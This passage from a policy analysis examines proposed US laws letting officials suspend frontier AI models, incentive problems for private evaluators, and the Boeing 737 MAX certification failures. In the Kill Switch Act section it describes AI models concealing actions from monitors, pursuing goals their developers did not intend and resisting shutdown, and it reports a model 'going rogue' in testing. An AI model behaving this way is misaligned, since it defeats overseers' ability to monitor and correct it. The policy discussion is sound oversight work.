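days after service. Applying on day 1 brings the limit down to day 38, while applying on day 8 or later gains nothing. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the provisional order can run until day 45. But the Secretary cannot issue a final order without first deciding the application, so an official who stalled would lose the restriction altogether. This is a good rule, because delay costs the government more than it costs the company.

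A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer has no right to a hearing on a renewal but can go to court. Since developers release new frontier models every few months, 135 days could be most of a model's commercial life.

Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. Without this rule, a company could make small changes and release the same model under another name. But companies often use one model to help train the next, so an order against one model could delay much of a company's research.

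Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation. Each day counts separately, so a violation that continued for 90 days could bring penalties of up to $900 million. Willful violation is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The order also binds outsiders who knowingly help the developer violate it, which would include a cloud company that kept serving the model. It would not bind people unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and were acting on their own.

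### Six weeks without a judge

No court may review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. Until then, the developer's only remedies are the hearing and an application to lift the order, and the Secretary decides both.

If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final order, the developer may never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. An official could therefore take a product off the market for 45 days without ever defending the decision to a judge. Anthropic's models were off the market for about 18 days in June, so a provisional order could have covered that whole period. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, although nothing in Section 8 stops the developer from doing so.

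The bill makes only a narrow exception for constitutional claims. It preserves a claim that Section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A company that thought the Secretary was punishing it for criticising the president would instead be claiming that an official had used a valid law for an unconstitutional purpose. A judge might read the exception broadly enough to cover that, since courts are reluctant to shut out constitutional claims, but the text does not clearly allow it. This is probably the bill's worst flaw in protecting against political abuse.

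There is a serious case for delaying court review. A developer's lawyers could go to court within hours, before the government had finished its tests, and a judge with no technical staff might restore access to a model that helps people make pathogens. The harm could be irreversible, whereas a company can usually recover from six weeks of lost sales. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint would give officials only 72 hours before they had to ask a court for more time. Congress could also keep the general bar on early review but make one exception, for claims that an order was retaliation.

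Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force unless the judge pauses it. The judge can set it aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge decides whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, not whether the model is too dangerous. The standard therefore protects developers less well against a biased order backed by a competent technical memo than against a careless one.

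Using one court helps somewhat with equal treatment. Neither side can look for a friendly judge elsewhere, and the same small group of judges would see every challenge, so they might notice if similar models had been treated differently.

### Reasons, evidence and a way out

A final order must include a written statement of the facts and the Secretary's main reasons, while a provisional order need only state its "preliminary basis". If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, the department must apply them and attach the results before making a final finding. But Section 8 doesn't require anyone to publish such methods, and a Secretary who publishes none can skip the technical assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring publication. Companies would then know the test in advance, and outsiders could check whether officials had applied it equally to every company.

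At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase. In the federal rules for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". A low standard makes sense for an emergency, but the same hearing can also lead to a 90-day final order.

The developer gets much better access to the evidence. The Secretary must hand over "all information on which the Secretary relied", and Section 8 makes no exception for classified material. If the case depended on intelligence, the official would have to share it with the company or expect a dispute over withholding it. Anthropic says it had only verbal evidence of the jailbreak in June, and Bullock writes that the government acted "with no due process for the affected company".

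The hearing is less independent than it looks, because the Secretary, a political appointee whom the president can dismiss, can conduct it personally or choose the officer who does. The Under Secretary for AI Security must be consulted, but is appointed by the Secretary and has no veto. Agencies often hear the first challenge to their own decisions, which is tolerable when a court can intervene soon afterwards. But under Section 8, a court could not intervene until the Secretary had rejected the developer's case and issued a final order. An administrative judge from outside the department would be a better choice, if Congress could find one with enough technical help.

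Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. In June, one official said Anthropic's models had to stay off until the government had hardened its own systems. The bill would have required the Secretary to put such a condition in writing but would not have forbidden it, because the conditions need not be within the developer's control. The Secretary must lift an order once the imminent risk has gone, even if the stated conditions remain unmet. A developer can apply for this at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days.

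The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions to protect trade secrets, national security and similar interests. The Secretary sends refusals to lift an order only to the developer. Outsiders could therefore see which companies had won relief but not which had been refused it, and they would need both to detect favouritism.

The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same or a substantially similar use of a model unless the facts are materially different. This stops the Secretary from endlessly repeating the same 45-day order without a judge, but the limit is easy to get around. People keep finding new jailbreaks, and each could count as a new fact. A company's next model might also count as a different use.

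Congress is probably the best check for the first six weeks. Within three days, the Secretary must send each order to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both Judiciary committees, with its preliminary basis and any explanation for acting without notice. Members of the opposition party sit on all four committees and could ask awkward questions in public. However, Congress could not lift the order without passing a law, and the Secretary may put part of the explanation in a classified annex.

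### No duty to treat like models alike

Section 8 has no equal-treatment clause of the kind Anthropic proposed in June. The Secretary could suspend one company's model and leave a rival's equally capable model on sale without mentioning the rival.

A developer could tell the court that the unexplained difference was arbitrary, a familiar argument in administrative law, but this would be hard to prove. The court would mainly look at the material the Secretary had considered, and an official who never examined the rival's model would have nothing about it on file. The rival's evaluator might have sent the government a full report, but the bill exempts such reports from the Freedom of Information Act. A simple amendment requiring every finding to list comparable models and explain why the order does not cover them would help. It would also improve safety, because if one model is too dangerous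 to sell, another with the same abilities and similar safeguards probably is too.

Favouring a friend would be easier still, because the Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to. If an evaluator refers a favoured company's model, the Secretary can choose not to act, and Section 8 does not require an explanation. The reports that Congress receives every six months on the use of the power must cover orders, hearings and lawsuits, but need not cover referrals that the Secretary declined. Adding those referrals would take very little work and would help Congress spot unusual leniency.

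### The exclusive route and its limits

Only Section 8 would let federal officials, expressly including the president, restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not authorise such a restriction unless they expressly referred to Section 8. If an official relied on a law that did not, the restriction would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the Washington district court without waiting for a final order. Officials would have a practical reason to use Section 8, because it would give them up to 45 days before a judge could examine the merits.

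This protection depends on why the government acts, and the government could still act for most other reasons. In his June letter, Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, not an imminent catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary could send much the same letter and argue that the clause did not apply. The developer would reply that the clause covers any action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, and that the jailbreak was the real reason. To prove the real reason, the developer would probably need internal government messages.

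The clause also has the odd effect that an official who alleges a catastrophe must follow Section 8, with its deadlines and written reasons, while one who alleges a smaller danger can use whatever other powers the government has. Congress could avoid this by covering any federal order that restricts a model because of its capabilities, but that would be a much bigger change, affecting ordinary export controls and perhaps the government's own decisions about which models to buy.

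Informal pressure is harder still to prevent. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a release, so it might cover a request like the one the White House made to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. But the bill lets the developer sue, and a company that has agreed to wait in order to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to do so. Customers who lost access could not sue under this clause.

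### Asking a judge first

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had no emergency order in its frontier-model provisions. To act against a developer, the US attorney general would have had to sue, as would any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports. They could have sought penalties of up to $1 million a day and an injunction "ensuring compliance" with the law. If a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, its evaluator would have had seven days to refer the matter to these attorneys general.

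The government would therefore have had to prove a violation, not just danger. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have had to comply with their own published safety frameworks, which had to cover deployment decisions. If a company had promised not to release models above a certain level of risk, a court could have blocked it from releasing one. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to stop, so the draft gave developers a reason to promise little.

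This route protects a company better against a hostile official, who has to produce evidence in court before anything happens to the product. It also offers some protection against favouritism, because a state could sue a company that federal officials preferred to leave alone. But a state could not start a case over violations already in a pending federal suit, and if the federal government sued second, the state's case would pause. A US attorney general friendly to the company could therefore hold up state cases by filing a weak suit and not pursuing it. The frontier provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

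The draft was probably too slow for a real emergency, and it provided no way to act against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule. Section 8 solves both problems but removes early access to a judge.

### Shutdown by Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) reached the House on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

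The bill would require developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to use them. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model offered through an online service, if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million. The Secretary would have to revise these definitions every year, which leaves some room to change them so that they cover a company that criticises the government or exempt one that supports it.

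| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | Great American AI Act draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A judge | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What triggers it | Imminent catastrophic risk | A violation of the law | An incident that has already happened |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | The judge decides | No limit |
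| When a court can review it | After a final order | Before any restriction | From the day of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million a day | $1 million a day | $20 million a day |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower in one way, because the Secretary can act only after a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. This condition suits a model that resists shutdown, but not one that might help somebody make a pathogen, where the aim is to prevent any incident. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have qualified, since a user got round the safeguards and there was no reported harm on the scale the bill requires.

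In another way the trigger is very broad. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include any case in which a model conceals an action from a monitor or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. Today's models do such things often enough, at least in small ways, that an official who wanted an incident could probably find one at most large developers.

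The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a denial. The order remains in force in the meantime. It has no expiry date, and the bill doesn't say when the Secretary must lift it, so the developer might have to win in court or wait for officials to change their minds.

However, the bill is better than Section 8 in three ways. The developer can petition the federal appeals court in Washington immediately, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The Secretary's demands must be proportionate to the incident, so an official would have to justify a full shutdown when slowing the model down or suspending some accounts would be enough. The developer must also notify users of the order where practicable, which makes a secret shutdown of a popular model almost impossible.

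The positions of the two bills' sponsors may be converging. In August, after the OpenAI incident, FRONTIER Act cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models and pushed for a September committee vote, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). If Congress passed both July texts unchanged, they would conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to Section 8, so a Homeland Security order that cited a continuing catastrophic risk would arguably be unenforceable, while one that cited only a past incident might be enforceable.

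## Theory and field experiments on auditors and inspectors

An official with the power to suspend a model usually has to rely on someone else's test results. A private evaluator may skew its results to please the developer that pays it, and a government inspector may go easy on a friend or harass a critic. Economists have studied both problems, mostly in fields where it is easier to check afterwards who told the truth.

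### The evaluator's incentives

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a client's model is unsafe. It can test the model properly and report the danger, or it can pass the model anyway. A false pass benefits the evaluator in up to three ways:

- It keeps the client's future business (R). If an honest report would lose the client four times out of five, and the client is worth $10 million in future profit, R is $8 million.
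- The client may pay more for a favourable report (B), say $5 million.
- The evaluator can skimp on tests (C), saving $2 million.

Against this, the evaluator must weigh the chance q that someone discovers the false pass, and the loss L that would follow. Passing the model pays if

R + B + C > q × L

Let L, the future profit the evaluator would lose with its licence, be $50 million, roughly the profit from five such clients. If q is 2 per cent, the expected penalty is $1 million, against a gain of $15 million. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 30 per cent for honesty to be more profitable.

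Three reforms change different parts of the calculation. Random assignment removes R, because the client can neither dismiss nor rehire the evaluator. Pooled pay, in which all developers pay into a fund that pays evaluators a flat fee, removes B. Re-checks by a second body raise q. If that body repeats one assessment in five and catches half of the false passes among them, q rises to about 12 per cent.

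| Reforms in force | Gain from a false pass | Expected penalty | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| Random assignment | $7 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| Pooled pay | $10 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| Re-checks | $15 million | $6 million | Leniency |
| Random assignment and pooled pay | $2 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| Random assignment and re-checks | $7 million | $6 million | Leniency |
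| Pooled pay and re-checks | $10 million | $6 million | Leniency |
| All three | $2 million | $6 million | Honesty |

These figures are only illustrative. With a penalty of $100 million, for example, re-checks plus either of the other two reforms would be enough. But the figures show why a single reform can fail even if it is a good idea. With all three reforms in force, a developer would have to offer a bribe of more than $4 million to buy a false pass.

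The deterrent also depends on how many clients the evaluator has. If B and C are ignored, and an evaluator with N equally valuable clients loses them all when caught, honesty is more profitable only if q × N is greater than 0.8. At a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the evaluator needs more than 40 clients, and at 12 per cent it needs at least seven. The whole market under the FRONTIER Act has only about five clients, so the threat of losing a licence is weak as long as developers choose their evaluators, unless the evaluator has a lot of other business to lose.

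If officials hand out the work instead, R becomes the future assignments an evaluator would lose by displeasing the department, and only a lottery that officials cannot rig removes R.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these reforms comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that changed how auditors were assigned and paid.

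Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and made a false report grounds for losing certification. But many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000.

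The sample was 473 plants. A random 233 of them entered the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random,
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees,
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit, and
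- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with only a fifth of the repeat readings. An auditor inventing a reading would presumably choose a number just under the limit, because it passes the plant without looking suspiciously clean.

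The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. Better incentives therefore changed how auditors behaved, and the result doesn't just reflect honest firms volunteering. Auditors in the new system still reported too many readings just under the particulate limit, so some cheating continued.

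Plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that estimate comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

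The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed or whether all were necessary. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began. This may be a sign that the bonus had an effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Two years is also too short to find out whether the people doing the re-checks would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

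### Random assignment in Italian towns

A later reform in Italy, which covered most of the country, comes closer to isolating the effect of random assignment. Until 2011, Italian mayors chose the auditors who reviewed their towns' accounts. The national government, under pressure in the European debt crisis, replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its existing auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Mayors could not control these dates, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting.

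Before the reform, 57 per cent of auditors won a second term and 31 per cent lived in the town they audited. Afterwards both figures were about 1 per cent or lower. Towns with randomly assigned auditors repaid 9 per cent more debt and increased their net surpluses by 8 per cent, mostly by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it.

The reform had a bigger effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and so could still hope for reappointment, than where the auditor was in a second. This fits the model above and suggests, but doesn't prove, that R influences what auditors do. The evidence also suggests that random assignment can help without Gujarat's bonuses and frequent re-measurement, although Italy's national audit court was still monitoring the towns.

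A randomly assigned outsider owes the mayor nothing but knows less about the town. In a later version of the paper, Vannutelli finds larger effects where auditors had more expertise, and raises the possibility of a trade-off between bias and information. A lottery among AI evaluators would therefore work badly if half of them did not understand frontier models. A lottery also might not last, since large Italian municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit committees in December 2019.

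### Paying evaluators to catch unsafe developers

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model of the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and concludes that paying evaluators a bounty for every unsafe developer they catch fails as an incentive.

The model has a government, a group of private regulators and a group of AI companies. Each regulator chooses whether to be thorough or cheap. In the main example, being thorough costs a regulator one unit of profit and gives it a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a cheap regulator catches nobody. The companies race one another to market, and each sees how thorough its regulator is before deciding whether to develop safely. Skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60 per cent risk of disaster, and a regulator that catches a company slows it to half the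 speed of a safe one. With these numbers, unregulated companies take the risk even though society would prefer them not to, but a thorough regulator deters them.

The government can pay regulators in either of two ways. A bounty rewards them only when they catch an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays them every time, unless the government discovers that they missed one. If the payment is 1.2 units in both cases, the paper's formulas give regulators these profits:

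| How companies behave | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: cheap | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under a bounty, a thorough regulator deters the companies from cutting corners, so it has nobody left to catch and loses one unit. Regulators then learn to be cheap, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A bigger bounty wouldn't solve this. Above about 1.67 units, being thorough would be profitable while companies were misbehaving, but the income would disappear once they stopped. Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough regulator earns 0.2 and the cheap one earns nothing, because the government withholds the cheap regulator's payment for the companies it missed. The payment only has to exceed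 the extra cost of being thorough.

The vigilant incentive has a weakness when companies behave safely out of habit. A low-cost regulator then earns more than a thorough one, so regulators can become complacent until unsafe companies return. In the simulations, many regulators end up thorough, but not all.

Bounties also give regulators a reason to exaggerate dangers. A government could create a bounty by accident if it rated evaluators by how many serious flaws they reported and sent more work to those with the best ratings. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a vigilant incentive, since an evaluator keeps earning fees but can lose its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard.

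Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that has the same 60 per cent detection rate. Unlike the market, the government eliminates unsafe behaviour wherever society would want it to. But it also punishes risk-taking that society would prefer to allow, and on balance the market does better when nobody knows how dangerous AI is. This result depends heavily on assuming that the government regulator is always thorough, while private regulators give up where deterrence does not work, though a real agency can also change its priorities. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough. Catastrophic risk falls mainly on outsiders, so the market's main advantage is smallest for the risks that would justify blocking a release.

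The model matches companies with regulators, so companies can't shop for a lenient one, and it leaves out bribery and capture. Most critics of private evaluators worry about these problems. The model also assumes 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by imitating their more successful peers, whereas the handful of frontier developers would probably plan ahead. Its most useful lesson may be that private evaluators don't remove the need for a capable government, because someone has to discover what the evaluators miss.

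### Rules and official discretion

Officials sometimes know things that no rule could anticipate, such as an intelligence report or a developer's habit of hiding bad results. Discretion lets them act on this knowledge, but it also lets them help their friends and punish critics.

A simple version of the economists' argument compares the errors. Suppose the right level of restriction varies from model to model, with variance σ². A rule that treats every model as average has an expected squared error of σ². An official who looks at each case misjudges it with error variance e² and adds a bias b, for an expected squared error of e² + b². Discretion is therefore better if

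e² + b² < σ²

If strictness is measured on a ten-point scale and σ is 2, the rule scores 4. An official with an e of 1 and a bias of 1 scores 2, which is better than the rule. If the bias is 3, the official scores 10, which is much worse. Because the bias is squared, opposite biases do not cancel out, so an agency's average strictness is a poor measure of favouritism. An official who is three points too harsh on a critic and three too lenient on a friend is right on average, but does as much damage as one who is three points too harsh on everybody.

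The Italian results fit this logic, since removing the mayors' discretion helped most where the risk of a captured auditor had been highest. A second experiment in Gujarat found a case where discretion was valuable. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments, reports that it covered 960 plants and that the pollution regulator's own staff did the inspections. For 481 plants, the researchers paid for enough extra visits to reach the legal minimum and allocated those visits at random. The other 479 stayed under the old system, in which officials largely decided whom to inspect.

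*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that extra random inspections more than doubled the inspection rate but improved compliance only slightly. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones officials chose. When officials decided where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to pollute most ten times. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the officials had poor information.

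The threefold figure comes from a simulation, not from a direct comparison between two groups of plants. The simulation assumes that officials choose inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible, so it measures the value of their knowledge and doesn't test whether they spared their friends. However, the random visits did find fewer of the worst offenders, and that finding doesn't depend on the assumption.

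Officials in this experiment had discretion over where to inspect. This is less dangerous than discretion over what to shut down, because an unnecessary closure can ruin a business, while an unnecessary inspection wastes a few days. For AI, this supports giving an agency fairly broad discretion to order extra assessments but letting it block releases only on listed grounds. Capping the number of extra assessments per developer, or requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each one, would limit harassment. Assigning some assessments at random would also give outsiders a baseline for judging the ones officials chose. With about five developers, though, it would take years to learn much from that comparison.

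### From pollution to AI models

The Gujarat re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets and with the same methods as the original auditors, then compared the readings with a numerical limit. No comparable measurement exists for the probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so a re-checker who arrives at a higher figure cannot tell whether the first evaluator was lenient or honestly disagreed.

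This weakens re-checks more than it first appears. An evaluator is deterred only by the extra risk that a false report brings, so the expected penalty in the model should really be

(q for a false report − q for an honest one) × L

Suppose re-checks condemn 12 per cent of false reports but also 9 per cent of honest ones, because the re-checker's own judgement is unreliable. The deterrent is then the 3-point difference multiplied by $50 million, or $1.5 million. That is less than the $2 million an evaluator saves by skimping on tests, so leniency is again more profitable, even with all three reforms. Harsher penalties would help a little, but they would also drive out honest evaluators. Unreliable judgement also weakens the vigilant incentive, because the government can't withhold payment for a miss it doesn't recognise.

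Re-checks should therefore focus on the parts of an assessment that a second team can repeat. That team could run the same test questions on the same version of the model, or spend the same number of hours trying to break its safeguards. It could also read the logs to check whether the first team did the work it reported, which would have exposed much of the cheating in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical contract by Rahman in which the overseer secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. A government could adapt this by giving evaluators a model with a planted weakness. It would then know what they should find, although planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

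Random assignment and pooled pay carry over better, because neither requires anyone to measure catastrophic risk. They would need some adjustment, because an evaluator takes months to learn a frontier developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a new client's operations, and Italy's three-year terms may be a reasonable model. Neither reform would stop an evaluator's staff from hoping for a job at the company they are assessing. That hope is another form of R, and perhaps a large one because the industry pays so well.

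In Gujarat, honest reports also changed plants' behaviour only where the plants expected punishment. The FRONTIER Act's July text lists no penalty for rejecting a recommended fix, so better incentives for evaluators could produce accurate reports that developers ignore unless officials step in.

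## The record of certifiers in aviation, medical devices and auditing

Aviation, medical device and audit regulators have relied on private testers for decades, and each system has had a major failure that investigators later examined in public. These histories are messier evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but they show how officials act when a large company is in a hurry, which an experiment can't easily reproduce.

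### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A new airliner needs three approvals from the FAA: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The type certificate is the closest parallel to permission to release an AI model.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the certification process into seven phases. Early on, the agency sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that no rule covers, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then drafts a plan showing how it will prove compliance with each rule, by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The main tests begin only after the FAA has evaluated this plan. The FAA inspects prototypes, oversees flight tests and issues the certificate once it has verified that the design meets every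 requirement. An AI regulator copying this process would start without a certification basis, because nobody has written comparable rules for frontier models.

The FAA delegates most of the detailed findings. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, set up in 2005, it authorises a manufacturer to run an internal unit whose members decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design comply. The manufacturer employs and pays them, though in law they act independently of it when doing this work. The FAA can withdraw the authority at any time and reverse their decisions. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to figures in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

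The main reason is a shortage of staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) reports that the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 employees and a budget of $260 million to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office whose main job is overseeing Boeing's airliners had about 40 people. Even so, the service's budget was at least 17 times CAISI's.

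An "FAA-style" regulator therefore already combines public decisions with private testing. Its private testers are less independent than the evaluators in the FRONTIER Act, who would at least work for a separate organisation. A law that copied the FAA faithfully would have Anthropic's and OpenAI's own employees sign off most of the tests on their models.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and treating the MAX as a variant avoided a completely new certification. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors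 that measure the angle of the aircraft to the airflow.

The FAA meant to delegate routine work and keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 737 MAX project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, and in September the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic. But Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes, which significantly increased the system's power to lower the plane's nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The FAA therefore delegated approval of a critical system when its understanding of that system was out of date.

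Boeing's authorised representatives, the employees acting for the FAA, could have corrected this. The House committee's Democratic staff documented four failures to do so:

- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that doing so would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, a result the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed four seconds.
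- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activations and faulty sensor data, and colleagues failed to deal with them properly.
- Another knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work.

The staff found no evidence that any of these representatives told the FAA. No rule required some of them to pass the information on. Pressure from the company may also have kept some quiet. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

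On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for the problem. In late November it estimated that, without a software fix, the design would cause about 15 crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft almost immediately. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept it on the ground for 20 months.

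The FAA already had unquestioned power to ground the fleet after the first crash, and it had a written estimate of the danger, but it chose to wait. That decision looks worse in hindsight than it did then, because the estimated 15 crashes would have been spread over decades and officials expected a fix within months. A statute can give an AI regulator the same power, but it can't easily make officials use it against a product that a major company and its customers depend on.

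### What the inquiries found

The House staff blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's "regulatory capture". They found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's engineers in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable problem in the MAX and on lightning protection in another Boeing airliner. The Republican majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, even during the MAX's recertification. The charge of undue company influence is harder to dismiss as partisan because staff from both parties made it.

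In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. An outside check can therefore complete every required step and still miss the main danger, and a law that relies mostly on procedures to judge AI evaluators has the same weakness.

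An international panel of aviation regulators criticised reviewing each design change separately and wanted the FAA to examine how a change affects the whole aircraft. This matters for AI because companies often build a new model on an earlier one, and testing only the changes could miss how the new parts interact with the old.

### What changed after 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but made several changes that could carry over to AI evaluators:

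- The FAA approves each member of a manufacturer's ODA unit.
- Supervisors who harass unit members, or load them with conflicting work, break the law.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical design information, including newly discovered problems, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
- FAA technical advisers work with the units of large manufacturers, and neither side may block communication between them.
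- FAA staff can't earn bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

The disclosure rule is probably the most important, because it addresses the gap in the law that the House staff found. The ban on bonuses reversed the direction of earlier policy. Weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress had ordered the FAA to set performance goals for faster certification and to make full use of delegation. The 2020 act repealed that order.

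The act also lets a company appeal against technical findings, first to a senior FAA official, who must give a written decision, and then to the agency's head. During the appeal, FAA employees may not discuss it privately with the company, and an official who learns of such a conversation must publish the details. No court can review the result, which is a serious gap, but the ban on private contact protects well against favouritism. A similar rule would have put Anthropic's private talks with officials in June 2026 on the public record.

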